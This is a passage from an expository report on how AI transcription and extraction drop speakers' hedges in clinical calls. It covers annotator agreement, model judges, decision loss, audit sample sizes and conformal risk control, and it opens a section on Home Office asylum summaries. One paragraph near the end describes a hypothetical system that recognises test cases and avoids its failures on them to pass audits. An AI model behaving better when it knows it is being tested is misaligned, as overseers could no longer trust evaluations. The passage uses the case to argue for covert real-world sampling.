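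The overall agreement of 98% doesn't show whether the specialists agreed on the timing questions, as the researchers partly concede. With 25 patients, the four timing questions account for at most 100 of the 4,214 answers, and disagreement on 2% of all answers comes to about 84. The specialists could therefore have disagreed on most of the timing questions and still reached 98% overall. Agreement by category would settle this, but the researchers didn't record it.

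A study of hedges should therefore report agreement separately for the hedged fields and keep the individual labels. If two of three nurses label the harness caller's blackout field "unsure" and one labels it "no", a majority vote makes "unsure" the only right answer. Giving a model two thirds of a point for "unsure" and one third for "no" would reflect that a competent nurse might enter either. Matheson and colleagues similarly suggest that where experts disagree, the training target should be a spread of defensible answers.

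In the clinic, such a score can count a listening error as ambiguity, since nurses sometimes disagree only because one of them missed the word "think". It makes sense to have the nurses listen again before treating their disagreement as real ambiguity.

### Using a model as the judge

Marking every qualifier by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model compare the record with the transcript. Dalmia and colleagues used exact matching for dates, numbers and yes-or-no fields, and reserved the model judge for names, which have several correct spellings. This division makes sense because a program can compare two dates without judgement.

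Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark answers, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the ones marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3% of these as possibly right, which suggests that Gemini seldom failed a good answer. The review didn't cover the answers Gemini had accepted, so it doesn't show how often Gemini passed a bad one. With lost hedges, a judge is more likely to pass a bad record than to fail a good one, because "no" looks like a reasonable version of "I don't think so".

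The two models that sorted the failures by cause assigned the same cause 84% of the time (κ = 0.81), and both attributed about 72% of the failures to visual perception. They differed more over hedging, which one found in 19% of the failed answers and the other in 13%. The tested models had written these hedges themselves, and nobody systematically checked the labels against human ones. But if two strong models differ this much over hedges in written answers, a tester should check either model's labels before relying on them for a caller's spoken hedges, such as "well, not today."

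The check is to have people label a few hundred records, with plenty of hedged statements among them, and to measure two rates. One is the share of real losses that the judge catches, s, and the other is the share of sound records that it wrongly flags, f. If the judge flags a share q of all records, the true share with a lost hedge is approximately

(q − f) / (s − f)

For example, a judge that catches 70% of losses and wrongly flags 4% of sound records might flag 10% of a clinic's calls. The true rate would be (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04), or about 9%. If it flagged 5% of the calls, the true rate would be 1.5%, and most of its flags would be false. At the error rates that Hippocratic AI reports, well under 1%, such a judge would be useless for estimating the total, though it could still pick out calls for a person to replay.

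## When a lost qualifier changes the decision

A clinic may know that its software drops a hedge in 9% of calls without knowing how many callers got the wrong appointment. Suppose a caller says of a blackout, "I think it was Tuesday." If the software only checks whether the blackout happened this month, losing "I think" doesn't affect which appointment it offers. But recording "I don't think I've passed out" as "I haven't passed out" could change the appointment.

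*Decision loss* is how much worse the expected outcome is when someone decides from the record instead of from the statement. A record can lose a lot of information without any decision loss if the missing information wouldn't have changed what anyone did.

### A worked example

In an invented case, 1,000 callers all have "no" in the clinic's field for loss of consciousness. Of these, 800 denied it flatly, and 2% of them (16 people) have a serious cause behind their symptoms. The other 200 hedged, as the harness caller did, and 15% of them (30 people) have a serious cause. A same-day visit counts as a loss of 1 unit and always prevents the harm, while missing a serious cause counts as a loss of 10. A same-day visit is therefore worthwhile when the risk is above 10%.

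| | Hedge kept | Hedge lost |
|---|---|---|
| 800 flat denials | Routine: 16 missed, cost 160 | Routine: 16 missed, cost 160 |
| 200 hedged denials | Same-day: none missed, cost 200 | Routine: 30 missed, cost 300 |
| Expected cost per call | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Without the hedge, the clinic has 1,000 identical records with an average risk of 4.6%, so its best choice is a routine appointment for everyone. The decision loss is 0.46 − 0.36, or 0.10 per call. All 30 additional missed cases are people who told the agent they weren't sure.

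If the hedged callers' risk were 8% instead of 15%, they would still be four times as likely to be seriously ill as the callers who gave a flat denial, so the hedge would still be informative. But 8% is below the threshold, so the clinic would offer both groups a routine appointment even if it knew who had hedged. The expected cost would be 0.32 either way, and the decision loss would be zero.

The loss also depends on how much harm a missed case does. In this table, the risk for hedged callers is again 15%, and only that harm varies.

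| Cost of a missed cause | Best choice with the hedge | Best choice without it | Decision loss per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Routine for all | Routine for all | 0 |
| 10 | Same-day for hedged callers only | Routine for all | 0.10 |
| 20 | Same-day for hedged callers only | Routine for all | 0.40 |
| 30 | Same-day for hedged callers only | Same-day for all | 0.32 |
| 60 | Same-day for all | Same-day for all | 0 |

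At a cost of 30, the clinic misses nobody, but it gives same-day visits to 800 people, most of whom don't need them. Losing a qualifier can lead to wasted appointments as well as missed illness.

These figures assume the clinic knows that a "no" in its records means a 4.6% risk. A nurse who takes every "no" for a flat denial will assume 2%. At a cost of 10 this makes no difference, because routine appointments are the best choice at both risks. At a cost of 30, the nurse would offer everyone a routine appointment, at an expected cost of 1.38 per call, and the loss would rise from 0.32 to 0.70. Strengthening a statement can therefore do more damage than an equally large omission that the reader knows about.

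A real clinic would have to find out how often hedged denials and flat denials turn out to be wrong, which requires patients' outcomes as well as their transcripts. None of the studies described so far measured these error rates.

### Why processing can't add information

Let Y be whether the caller's symptoms have a serious cause, X the statement, and Z the record. If the software makes the record from the statement alone, the three form a chain, Y → X → Z. Someone who already has the statement then learns nothing more about Y from the record.

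The *data processing inequality* is a theorem about such chains:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I is *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal only if the record keeps all the statement's information about Y. The theorem holds for any processing, even if it involves some randomness. A better model can lose less information about Y, but no model can add any. For example, Rabaey and colleagues' software added an enlarged heart to every report of heart failure, which supplied general medical knowledge but no new evidence about the patient.

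The information lost in the worked example is the uncertainty about illness without the hedge, minus the average uncertainty with it:

I(X; Y | Z) = h(0.046) − 0.8 × h(0.02) − 0.2 × h(0.15) ≈ 0.0236 nats

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The total uncertainty, h(0.046), is about 0.187 nats, so the hedge removes roughly an eighth of it.

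Decision loss is defined similarly, but with expected loss in place of uncertainty. Let R(X) be the lowest expected loss that any decision rule can achieve using the statement, and R(Z) the lowest using the record. The decision loss is R(Z) − R(X), which is never negative for a chain of this kind. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) calls this difference the excess minimum risk.

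### Which of two forms is better?

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. The result goes back to Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it as three conditions on two sources, σ and σ′, that are either all true or all false:

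- σ′ is a *garbling* of σ, meaning that someone could produce σ′ from σ by a fixed, possibly random, procedure K. In symbols, σ′ = Kσ.
- Every strategy that is possible with σ′ is also possible with σ.
- Every decision-maker who reasons by probability does at least as well with σ, whatever their costs and initial beliefs.

For the clinic's blackout field, K is a small table of probabilities.

| Record | "I passed out" | "I don't think I've passed out" | "I haven't passed out" |
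|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical, so nobody can tell from "no" what the caller said. The record is a garbling of the statement, so the statement is at least as good a basis for any decision.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the same idea using the probabilities a decision-maker ends up with. A more informative source spreads these probabilities further apart without changing their average. The statement separates callers into a 2% group and a 15% group, while the record puts everyone at 4.6%, the weighted average of the two.

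The converse of the theorem also holds. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if σ′ is not a garbling of σ, then σ′ is strictly better for some decision. When a clinic compares two forms, often neither is a garbling of the other, so each is strictly better for some decision.

Suppose the clinic has room for only one more field, which could record either whether the caller hedged or whether a close relative died young of heart disease. Among the 1,000 callers, say 20% of those with a serious cause and 1% of the others mention such a death. The expected costs per call are as follows.

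| Cost of a missed cause | With the hedge field | With the family field |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The hedge carries more information about illness than the family history does (0.024 nats against 0.017), but the family history is the better field to keep when a missed cause counts as a loss of 5. At that loss, a visit is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%. Callers who hedge never reach that level, while the few callers with the family history have a risk of about 49%. A developer who chooses fields by how much information they keep can therefore choose the wrong one.

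According to Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, two kinds of error are enough for the comparison when there are only two possible states, such as ill and not ill. Here, the two errors are missed cases and unnecessary visits. Offering visits to everyone who hedged misses 35% of the serious causes and calls in 18% of the other callers. Offering them to everyone with the family history misses 80% and calls in 1%. Which policy is better depends on how bad each kind of error is.

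### A bound on the loss

A developer may not know the consequences of every decision that people will later make from a record. In *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) prove that a record avoids decision loss under every possible cost function only if it is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the statement provides no further information about Y once the record is known.

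In the clinic with an 8% risk among hedged callers, leaving the hedge out of the record does no harm when a missed cause counts as a loss of 10, because the decision is the same without it. If another department uses the same records for a decision where a missed cause counts as a loss of 15, the threshold falls to 6.7%, below the 8% risk, and the missing hedge adds a loss of 0.04 per call.

Györfi and colleagues also limit how large the loss can be. If costs run from 0 to some maximum M, then

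R(Z) − R(X) ≤ M × √(I(X; Y | Z) / 2)

In the worked example, M is 10, so the bound is 10 × √(0.0236 / 2), or about 1.09, while the true loss is 0.10. The bound is higher than the cost of offering every caller a same-day visit, which is 1, so it isn't useful to this clinic.

The bound is large partly because of the square root, which turns a small loss of information into a much larger bound. For the bound to fall to 0.10, the hedge would have to carry only 0.0002 nats, less than a hundredth of what it carries. The formula also has to hold for every cost function with the same maximum, including ones where the hedge matters far more than here.

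A more general version of the bound, which Omanwar and colleagues restate, gives a better figure because it treats ill and healthy callers separately:

R(Z) − R(X) ≤ √(2 × E[σ²(Y)] × I(X; Y | Z))

If costs for one group vary over a range of width w, then w²/4 is a valid value of σ² for that group. Under the best rule, a seriously ill caller costs the clinic 10 after a flat denial and 1 after a hedged one, a width of 9. A healthy caller costs 0 or 1, a width of 1. The average σ² is 0.046 × 81/4 + 0.954 × 1/4, or 1.17, and the bound is about 0.235. That is much closer to 0.10, but calculating it requires the risks and the best rule for the full statement, and a clinic that has those can calculate the loss exactly.

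Omanwar and colleagues also derive bounds from other measures of information, which are sometimes tighter. One based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence with equal weights gives 1.04 here instead of 1.09. These results are more useful as a general guarantee than as an estimate. They guarantee that if a record loses almost no information, no decision with limited losses can become much worse.

### Stinard's ceiling on accuracy

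*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) proposes a limit on the accuracy of systems that discard assertion status. Such a system records that a note mentions pneumonia, but not whether the patient has it. If f is the share of mentions with any label other than "present", the proposed limit is 1 − f. In the hospital records of 43 patients, 618 of 3,943 stored facts (15.7%) had another label, so the limit would be 84.3%.

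Without labels, a system has to treat every mention of a condition alike. If it assumes that each one means the condition is present, it misreads every mention that means something else.

But "present" isn't always the best guess. Imagine 1,000 mentions, of which 900 are of diabetes, all present, and 100 are of pneumonia, 80 of them denials. The share that isn't present is 8%, so the ceiling should be 92%. A system that assumes "present" for diabetes and "absent" for pneumonia is right 98% of the time without seeing a single label. A ceiling that holds in general has to use the commonest label of each condition:

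accuracy ≤ Σ w(c) × max p(a | c)

where w(c) is condition c's share of all mentions and p(a | c) is the share of those mentions with label a. This is never lower than Stinard's figure, and it equals it only if "present" is the commonest label for every condition.

The ceiling also applies only if the system has no other clue to the right label. If the system keeps the sentence "no evidence of pneumonia", a language model can read the denial from the words. The result therefore applies better to the clinic's form, which doesn't keep the caller's words, than to a system that stores the notes without labels.

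The figure of 84.3% is also less exact than it looks. Stinard states the result for mentions but calculates it from stored facts. The share for mentions is 11.5%, which would make the ceiling 88.5%. A rule-based program assigned the labels. When Stinard, a physician, checked a sample of 189, the program was right on 89.4%, but only half of its "possible" labels were correct. The 618 facts include no family history, although the program has a label for it.

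Stinard's claim that the ceiling applies to "any downstream task" that uses the condition is too broad. A program that counts how often notes discuss pneumonia needs no labels and could be perfectly accurate. The ceiling limits how many labels a system can get right and counts every mistake equally, so it can't be used to calculate the decision loss. *ClinicalBench* includes a separate safety score that penalises a false "present" twice as heavily as other errors. The clinic would need to penalise a missed cause more heavily than a false "present", because missing a cause is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

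### Can a record be better than the statement?

The mathematics seems to settle this. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The software makes the record from the statement alone.
2. Anyone who has the statement can therefore produce the same record and apply any rule they would have applied to it.
3. The decision-maker uses whichever available rule has the lowest expected cost.
4. Costs depend only on the caller's condition and the action taken.
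5. So deciding from the statement can't have a higher expected cost than deciding from the record.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but in a real clinic several of them can be false. The software may use more than the statement, such as the caller's medical history, and the record could then be more useful than the call alone. It still couldn't be more useful than the call and the medical history together, so the clinic should compare the record with both. The rest of the argument still holds.

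The assumption that reading costs nothing is harder to defend. If a nurse's time costs 0.15 per transcript, reading every transcript costs more than the 0.10 per call it saves, and the clinic does better with the bare "no". But if the form had an "unsure" value, the software could offer same-day visits to callers who hedged without anyone reading a transcript. Even if a nurse read the transcripts of those 200 calls, the expected cost per call would be 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.39, still below the 0.46 for the bare "no".

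Software might also do worse with more text. Stinard had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 400 questions about the 43 patients. It scored 59.2% with all their notes and 60.2% with facts and passages that another program had selected, or 68.5% when that program was given each question's type in advance. The larger gain came entirely from two of the nine question types. On the other seven, the model got 211 of 320 right with all the notes and 210 with that selection, so the gain is weak evidence for giving a model less to read.

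The scores on those two types of question are doubtful. For questions about current conditions, the scoring program accepts any answer containing a word such as "current", and answers based on the selected facts often contain one. For questions about what had changed between admissions, the program marked 97% of the answers based on the selected facts correct, but Stinard checked a sample of 15 and found none fully correct. So the experiment doesn't show that reading everything made the model worse.

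### The case for simple forms

People may also use a full statement badly. Suppose that a nurse hears every call and offers same-day visits to 70% of the hedged callers. She also offers them to 20% of those who denied it flatly, because something irrelevant worried her, such as a shaky voice or a long story. If these choices have nothing to do with who is actually ill within each group, the expected cost is

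0.2 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5) + 0.8 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.52

That is worse than the 0.46 of a program that receives only "no" and offers everyone a routine appointment. The data processing inequality still holds, because the nurse has more information than the program but doesn't use the best rule. An irrelevant detail can also bias decisions consistently. If an accent or a job makes a nurse take some callers less seriously, a form without those details may be fairer as well as cheaper.

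In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and research since then has found that simple rules often match or beat unaided judgement. Given the same facts, a rule always gives the same answer, while a person's answer may vary with mood or fatigue.

This is a good reason to use a rule, but not to leave the hedge out of it. A rule that offers same-day visits to hedged callers is hardly more complicated than one that ignores hedges, and in the worked example its loss is 0.36, lower than that of either the nurse or the program that receives only "no". The advantage of a simple rule depends on somebody choosing the right few facts. A rule also can't take into account a fact that nobody thought to include, whereas a nurse who hears about the work harness may see at once that it could be pressing on the caller's neck or chest.

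Short forms also reduce the privacy risk of storing information, which the argument leaves out. The harness caller's statement includes his wife's observations and his brother's medical history, though neither relative was on the call. A leak of the full transcript would expose all three. If the expected privacy harm of keeping transcripts is more than 0.10 per call, it outweighs what the clinic gains from the hedge in this example.

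The clinic could, however, preserve the caller's uncertainty without keeping the transcript. It could store "unsure", which reveals little about anyone, and delete the recording. But then nobody could later check whether "unsure" was what the caller meant, so the clinic would need to keep at least a sample of the recordings until someone had compared them with the records.

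## What an audit sample can guarantee

Suppose the clinic keeps some of its recordings, and a nurse compares 300 randomly chosen hedged statements with their records and finds every hedge intact. The software may still lose hedges in statements she didn't check, but her result puts an upper limit on how often that is likely to happen.

### The rule of three

If the software mishandles a share p of all hedged statements, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

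(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, 300 checks with no errors put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. The exact formula gives the same limit after 299 checks. The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the true error rate were 1% or higher, a sample this large would contain no errors at most 5% of the time.

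*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without serious complications. None of the published series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The rule also works for small samples. For 20 checks that find no errors, it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact limit of 14%.

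If the sample contains one error, the nurse needs more checks to support the same claim, about 473 to show that the rate is below 1%. The clinic also has to fix the sample size in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if she can keep checking until the result looks good.

An upper limit is a poor estimate of the error rate. If the clinic expects 20,000 hedged statements next year and multiplies that by 1%, it will plan for 200 mishandled ones. But if every error rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the average rate after 300 clean checks would be 1/302, which gives about 66 mishandled statements. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. They recommend starting from whatever information is already available. Drug regulators' guidance uses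 the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

### When few calls contain a hedge

All 300 statements the nurse checked were hedged. If only 5% of calls contain a hedged statement, she would have about an even chance of finding 300 in 6,000 random calls, and would need about 6,600 calls for a 95% chance.

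deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculated what happens when auditors ignore this. In the calculation, a system may fail in at most 5% of cases. It fails in 2% of ordinary cases but in 15% of those from a group that makes up a twentieth of the total. An audit of 400 random cases passes this system 63% of the time. Showing that a sound system meets the limit for the group as well would take 312 cases from the group, and therefore 6,240 in total.

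deVadoss concludes that the ordinary audit is no evidence at all about the group, which goes slightly too far. A sample of 400 would contain about 20 cases from it, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of them would be a failure. An auditor who looked at those 20 separately would probably notice something wrong. But if all 20 were clean, Eypasch's figure shows how little that would prove, since the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

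It is much cheaper to sample by type of statement. The clinic sorts its calls into hedged and plain ones, draws a random sample from each pile, and weights the results by the size of the pile:

overall error rate = Σ wⱼ × eⱼ

where wⱼ is the share of all calls in pile j and eⱼ the error rate in the sample from it. Say the nurse finds 30 errors in 300 hedged calls and none in 300 plain ones. The estimate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0%, or 0.5%. Without the weights she would get 30 errors in 600 calls, or 5%, which is ten times too high.

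The clinic could also sort calls by other features. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the confidence that a model reports in its own output. Because the auditors still sample at random within each group, the estimate remains valid even if that confidence is badly calibrated, though sorting by a useless score has no benefit.

But someone first has to find the hedged calls. *ProxyGuard* (2026) notes that collecting 500 cases from a group that makes up 2% of a population may mean screening about 25,000, and that sample-size calculations leave out this screening. Software can do it, for instance by searching transcripts for "think" and "maybe", but it will miss some hedges. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains that missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because an auditor can measure false alarms by reading part of the small flagged set, while the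 missed cases are rare among all the unflagged calls.

Suppose the search finds 80% of the hedged calls, and the nurse's 300 clean checks all come from those. The 1% limit then applies only to the calls the search found. If the software mishandled every hedge that the search missed, the true rate could be almost 21%. To check 300 of the missed ones by random sampling, she would have to listen to nearly 29,000 of the remaining calls. The extraction model probably handles the missed hedges worst, because both the search and the model can miss a phrase like "well, not today".

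In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two models matched merchants' names to a database, and people were to review the cases where the models disagreed or lacked confidence. But in 46 cases both models wrongly answered that there was no match, so those cases never reached a reviewer. An audit therefore has to include some records that were not flagged for review.

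Ranking records by risk helps reviewers find errors, but checking only the riskiest records can miss most of them. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), 28% of the 500 translations ranked as riskiest had a major error, compared with an estimated 2.9% of the whole collection. Yet reviewing the riskiest fifth of the collection would catch only about 40% of the major errors.

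### Conformal risk control

An audit measures errors in records that already exist. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, uses a checked sample to decide which fields the software may fill in the first place. For one field on the clinic's form, it works like this:

1. The developer chooses a score that should be higher when the model's entry is more reliable, such as the share of repeated runs that give the same answer.
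2. People set reference labels for the field in n randomly chosen past calls.
3. For each possible threshold λ, the developer counts a loss of 1 for every call where the model's score reaches λ and its entry is wrong. Correct entries and unfilled fields count as 0.
4. The developer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies the formula below.
5. On new calls, the software fills the field only if the score reaches that threshold.

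The formula is

λ̂ = the lowest λ for which n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the average loss in the labelled calls, B is the largest possible loss (here 1) and α is the error rate that the clinic will accept. If k of the labelled entries are wrong at a given threshold, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. In this invented example, the clinic has 99 labelled calls and accepts an error rate of 5%.

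| Threshold | Fields filled | Filled wrongly | (k + 1)/(n + 1) | Wrong among filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 12 | 13% | 12.1% |
| 0.6 | 88 | 8 | 9% | 9.1% |
| 0.8 | 74 | 4 | 5% | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 4 | 5% | 6.7% |

The software should use 0.8, which leaves 25 of the 99 fields open.

The formula adds 1 as if the next caller's field were wrong. If the next call comes from the same population as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to hold any position among the n + 1 calls, so its expected loss is their average, which the formula keeps at or below α. Because of the added 1, a 5% target needs at least 19 labelled calls and a 1% target at least 99, even if there are no errors.

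The guarantee holds on average over all the samples that people might have labelled, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that lets through errors in more than 5% of fields. The 5% is a share of all fields, including those left open, so the error rate among the fields that the software fills can be higher, as the last column shows.

That last column also rises between 0.8 and 0.9, because the stricter threshold removes 14 correct entries and no wrong ones. The original proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so it doesn't cover the error rate among filled fields. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to some losses that rise, if adding or removing one labelled case has little effect on the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes an older workaround, which assigns each threshold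 the worst loss found at that threshold or any stricter one.

### Results on clinical text

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, applied a related method to 100 chest X-ray reports. They wanted at most 10% of the accepted findings to be wrong. To reach that on the calibration data, they had to reject 59.3% of what GPT-4.1 extracted and 19.6% of what Llama 4 Maverick extracted. On the test data, 12.4% of the accepted findings from GPT-4.1 and 13.0% of those from Llama 4 Maverick were wrong. One likely reason is that they took the lowest threshold that met the target in the calibration data, without the added 1, and controlled the error rate among accepted findings, which the original proof doesn't cover.

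Setting a separate threshold for each type of finding led to the rejection of every finding labelled uncertain from both models, because no threshold could bring the error rate for those findings down to 10%. Only 30.5% of GPT-4.1's uncertain findings and 44.4% of Llama's were correct. The thresholds also rejected more than half of every other type of finding from GPT-4.1, and 41.4% of the anatomical findings from Llama. A clinic with similar results would have to pass every uncertain finding to a person, along with many of the others.

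*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used conformal methods to mark likely errors in medical summaries for a clinician to check. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 set the reference labels. One part of the system flags source sentences that the summary seems to have omitted, with a target of missing no more than 15% of the omissions in an average document. An unlucky sample of labelled documents could produce a threshold that misses more than this, so the system limits the chance of that to 5%. This requires at least 19 labelled documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%, which is the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

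The system met its targets on average in all five collections of documents. For consultations, it missed 5.7% of omissions, and clinicians had to look at 29% of the transcript's sentences. For discharge summaries from long hospital records, they had to look at 66%. In a small trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, clinicians and the system together caught 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians alone, and reviews took no longer with the system.

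Such a system can penalise hedges, depending on how it defines a good output. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) describes software that decides which machine-written radiology reports to accept. It rewards definite statements to avoid selecting mostly reports that are too vague to be useful. If it were applied to records of a clinic's calls, the same reward would favour records that left out the speakers' hedges.

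### What abstention costs

Leaving a field unresolved, or passing it to a person, is called *abstention*. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the least that any method can get away with. If the model is wrong in a share μ of cases when it fills every field, and the clinic accepts an error rate of α among the filled ones, the software must abstain in at least

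(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of cases. Say the model mishandles 30 of 100 hedged statements and the clinic accepts 5%. In the best case, every field that the software leaves open is one it would have got wrong. It can then keep the 70 correct entries and between three and four wrong ones, and has to pass about 26 to a person.

Kotte's own tests used open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models averaged a 3.3% error rate when extracting data as JSON, so they could meet a 10% error target without abstaining. Even the largest was wrong 24% of the time when picking out names in news text, so it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases to meet the same target.

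Real scores don't separate right from wrong perfectly, so more cases have to be left to people than if they did. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports on a system that sorted hospital cases and was right in only 34.8% of them. With a threshold that raised its accuracy to 86%, it handled 8% of cases and left the rest to staff. At 98.6% accuracy, it handled 0.9%.

People also have to label the calibration sample by hand. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) studied clinicians who used a language model to extract data from patients' charts, and found that this labelling was a major bottleneck.

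How much abstention is worthwhile depends on how much harm mistakes do, which an error target such as 5% doesn't reflect. In the earlier example with 1,000 callers, the clinic's loss from a hedged caller is 1 unit if the record keeps the hedge and 1.5 if it doesn't, so losing the hedge adds 0.5. If a nurse always corrects the record and her time counts as a loss of 0.15 per call, passing her a call is worthwhile when the chance that the software lost the hedge is above 0.15/0.5, or 30%. If a missed serious cause counts as a loss of 20 instead of 10, losing the hedge adds 2 and the threshold falls to 7.5%.

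### Correcting a total

The clinic may also want overall figures, such as the share of callers who have had a blackout. If the software turns hedged answers into "no" more often than into "yes", its errors don't cancel out, and the figure will be too low however many calls it covers.

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the total with a small checked sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from an older technique in survey statistics. For an average, the formula is

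θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ)

The first term is the average of the software's entries, f(X), over N unchecked calls. The second is the average difference between f(X) and the nurse's entry, Y, over n checked calls.

Suppose the software records a blackout in 640 of 10,000 calls, or 6.4%. A nurse checks another 500 random calls. The software recorded a blackout in 30 of them, and she confirms those 30 and finds 15 more. The average difference between the software's records and hers is (30 − 45)/500, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected share is 6.4% + 3%, or 9.4%.

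The 95% interval around it is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. Here that is about 1.6 percentage points either way. From her 500 calls alone, the nurse would have estimated 9.0%, give or take 2.5 points. To match the corrected estimate's precision without the software, she would have to check about 1,300 calls.

The correction needs no assumption about how accurate the software is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, the correction is right on average at any sample size, as long as both samples come from the same population. It can still be imprecise, because here it depends entirely on the 15 blackouts that the software missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* describes a similar case where a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 that the AI had missed.

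Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024), in *From Narratives to Numbers*, tested a version of the method on spoken accounts. Interviewers ask relatives what happened in places where most people die outside hospital, and researchers infer the cause of death from the answers. To study how causes of death varied with age, they kept the true causes for 20% of deaths at a site in Uttar Pradesh and used models' guesses for the rest. The corrected results came close to those from the full set of true causes whichever model made the guesses, even though the best model, GPT-4, got only 75% of the individual causes right.

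The clinic's corrected total has the same weakness. It implies that about 300 of the 10,000 unchecked callers had a blackout but have "no" in their records, and it can't show which 300. Those records remain uncorrected, so the booking software will still offer these callers routine appointments.

### When the assumptions fail

All these methods assume that future calls will resemble the checked ones. Kotte set thresholds on one collection of text and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. The new texts were much harder, with error rates of 40% or more before any abstention. A monitor that received the right answer for every item, including those where the software had abstained, kept the error rate within the target in all 16 cases. A clinic could supply those answers only by having people check every call, at least for a while.

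The sample also has to come from real calls. In another of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails in 6% of real cases, over the 5% limit. If it can recognise test cases and avoids 60% of its failures on them, it passes an audit of 400 test cases 74% of the time. If auditors secretly draw the cases from real use instead, it passes 0.2% of the time.

A new model needs a new audit, since Murin found that changing models altered the main reason for admission in almost half of the summaries. But every audit is another chance for bad software to pass. deVadoss simulated series of 24 audits in which about 30% of the versions had an error rate exactly at the limit and should have failed. In 23% of the series, at least one of these faulty versions passed.

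Every guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the reference labels. When two clinicians' labels replaced GPT-5's in a test on only 15 of Bedi and colleagues' consultations, the system missed 6.7% of omissions according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other, against a target of 15%. Bedi and colleagues also added artificial errors to the labels for fabrications, and the errors that matched the scoring model's own mistakes did the most damage. Lost hedges are likely to be errors of this kind, because the labeller may also record "I don't think I've passed out" as "no".

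Even with perfect labels, a guarantee about the average can hide poor results for one group, such as callers whose accent the speech recogniser can't handle. Shrestha and Kim found a similar gap in official drug labels, where GPT-4.1's overall error rate was 2.3% but only 74.3% of what it extracted about use in children was correct.

The clinic can set a separate threshold for each group if it knows the groups in advance and labels enough calls from each. Some groups are too small for that. For example, the clinic may never hear from a second person who blacks out in a work harness, so it can't estimate an error rate for callers like him from any sample.

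## Asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

Since April 2026 the Home Office, the interior ministry that decides asylum claims, has given its officials machine-written summaries of claimants' interviews. If a summary leaves out an important fact and nobody notices, the government may send someone back to a country where they face persecution. Like the clinic, the British asylum system relies on checks of a sample of summaries and on people who can go back to the original words.

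### From transcript to summary

An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense it so that officials can learn or revisit a case more quickly. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group after a six-month investigation, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt. Officials also use a second tool to search for information about claimants' home countries, but it doesn't process what claimants say.

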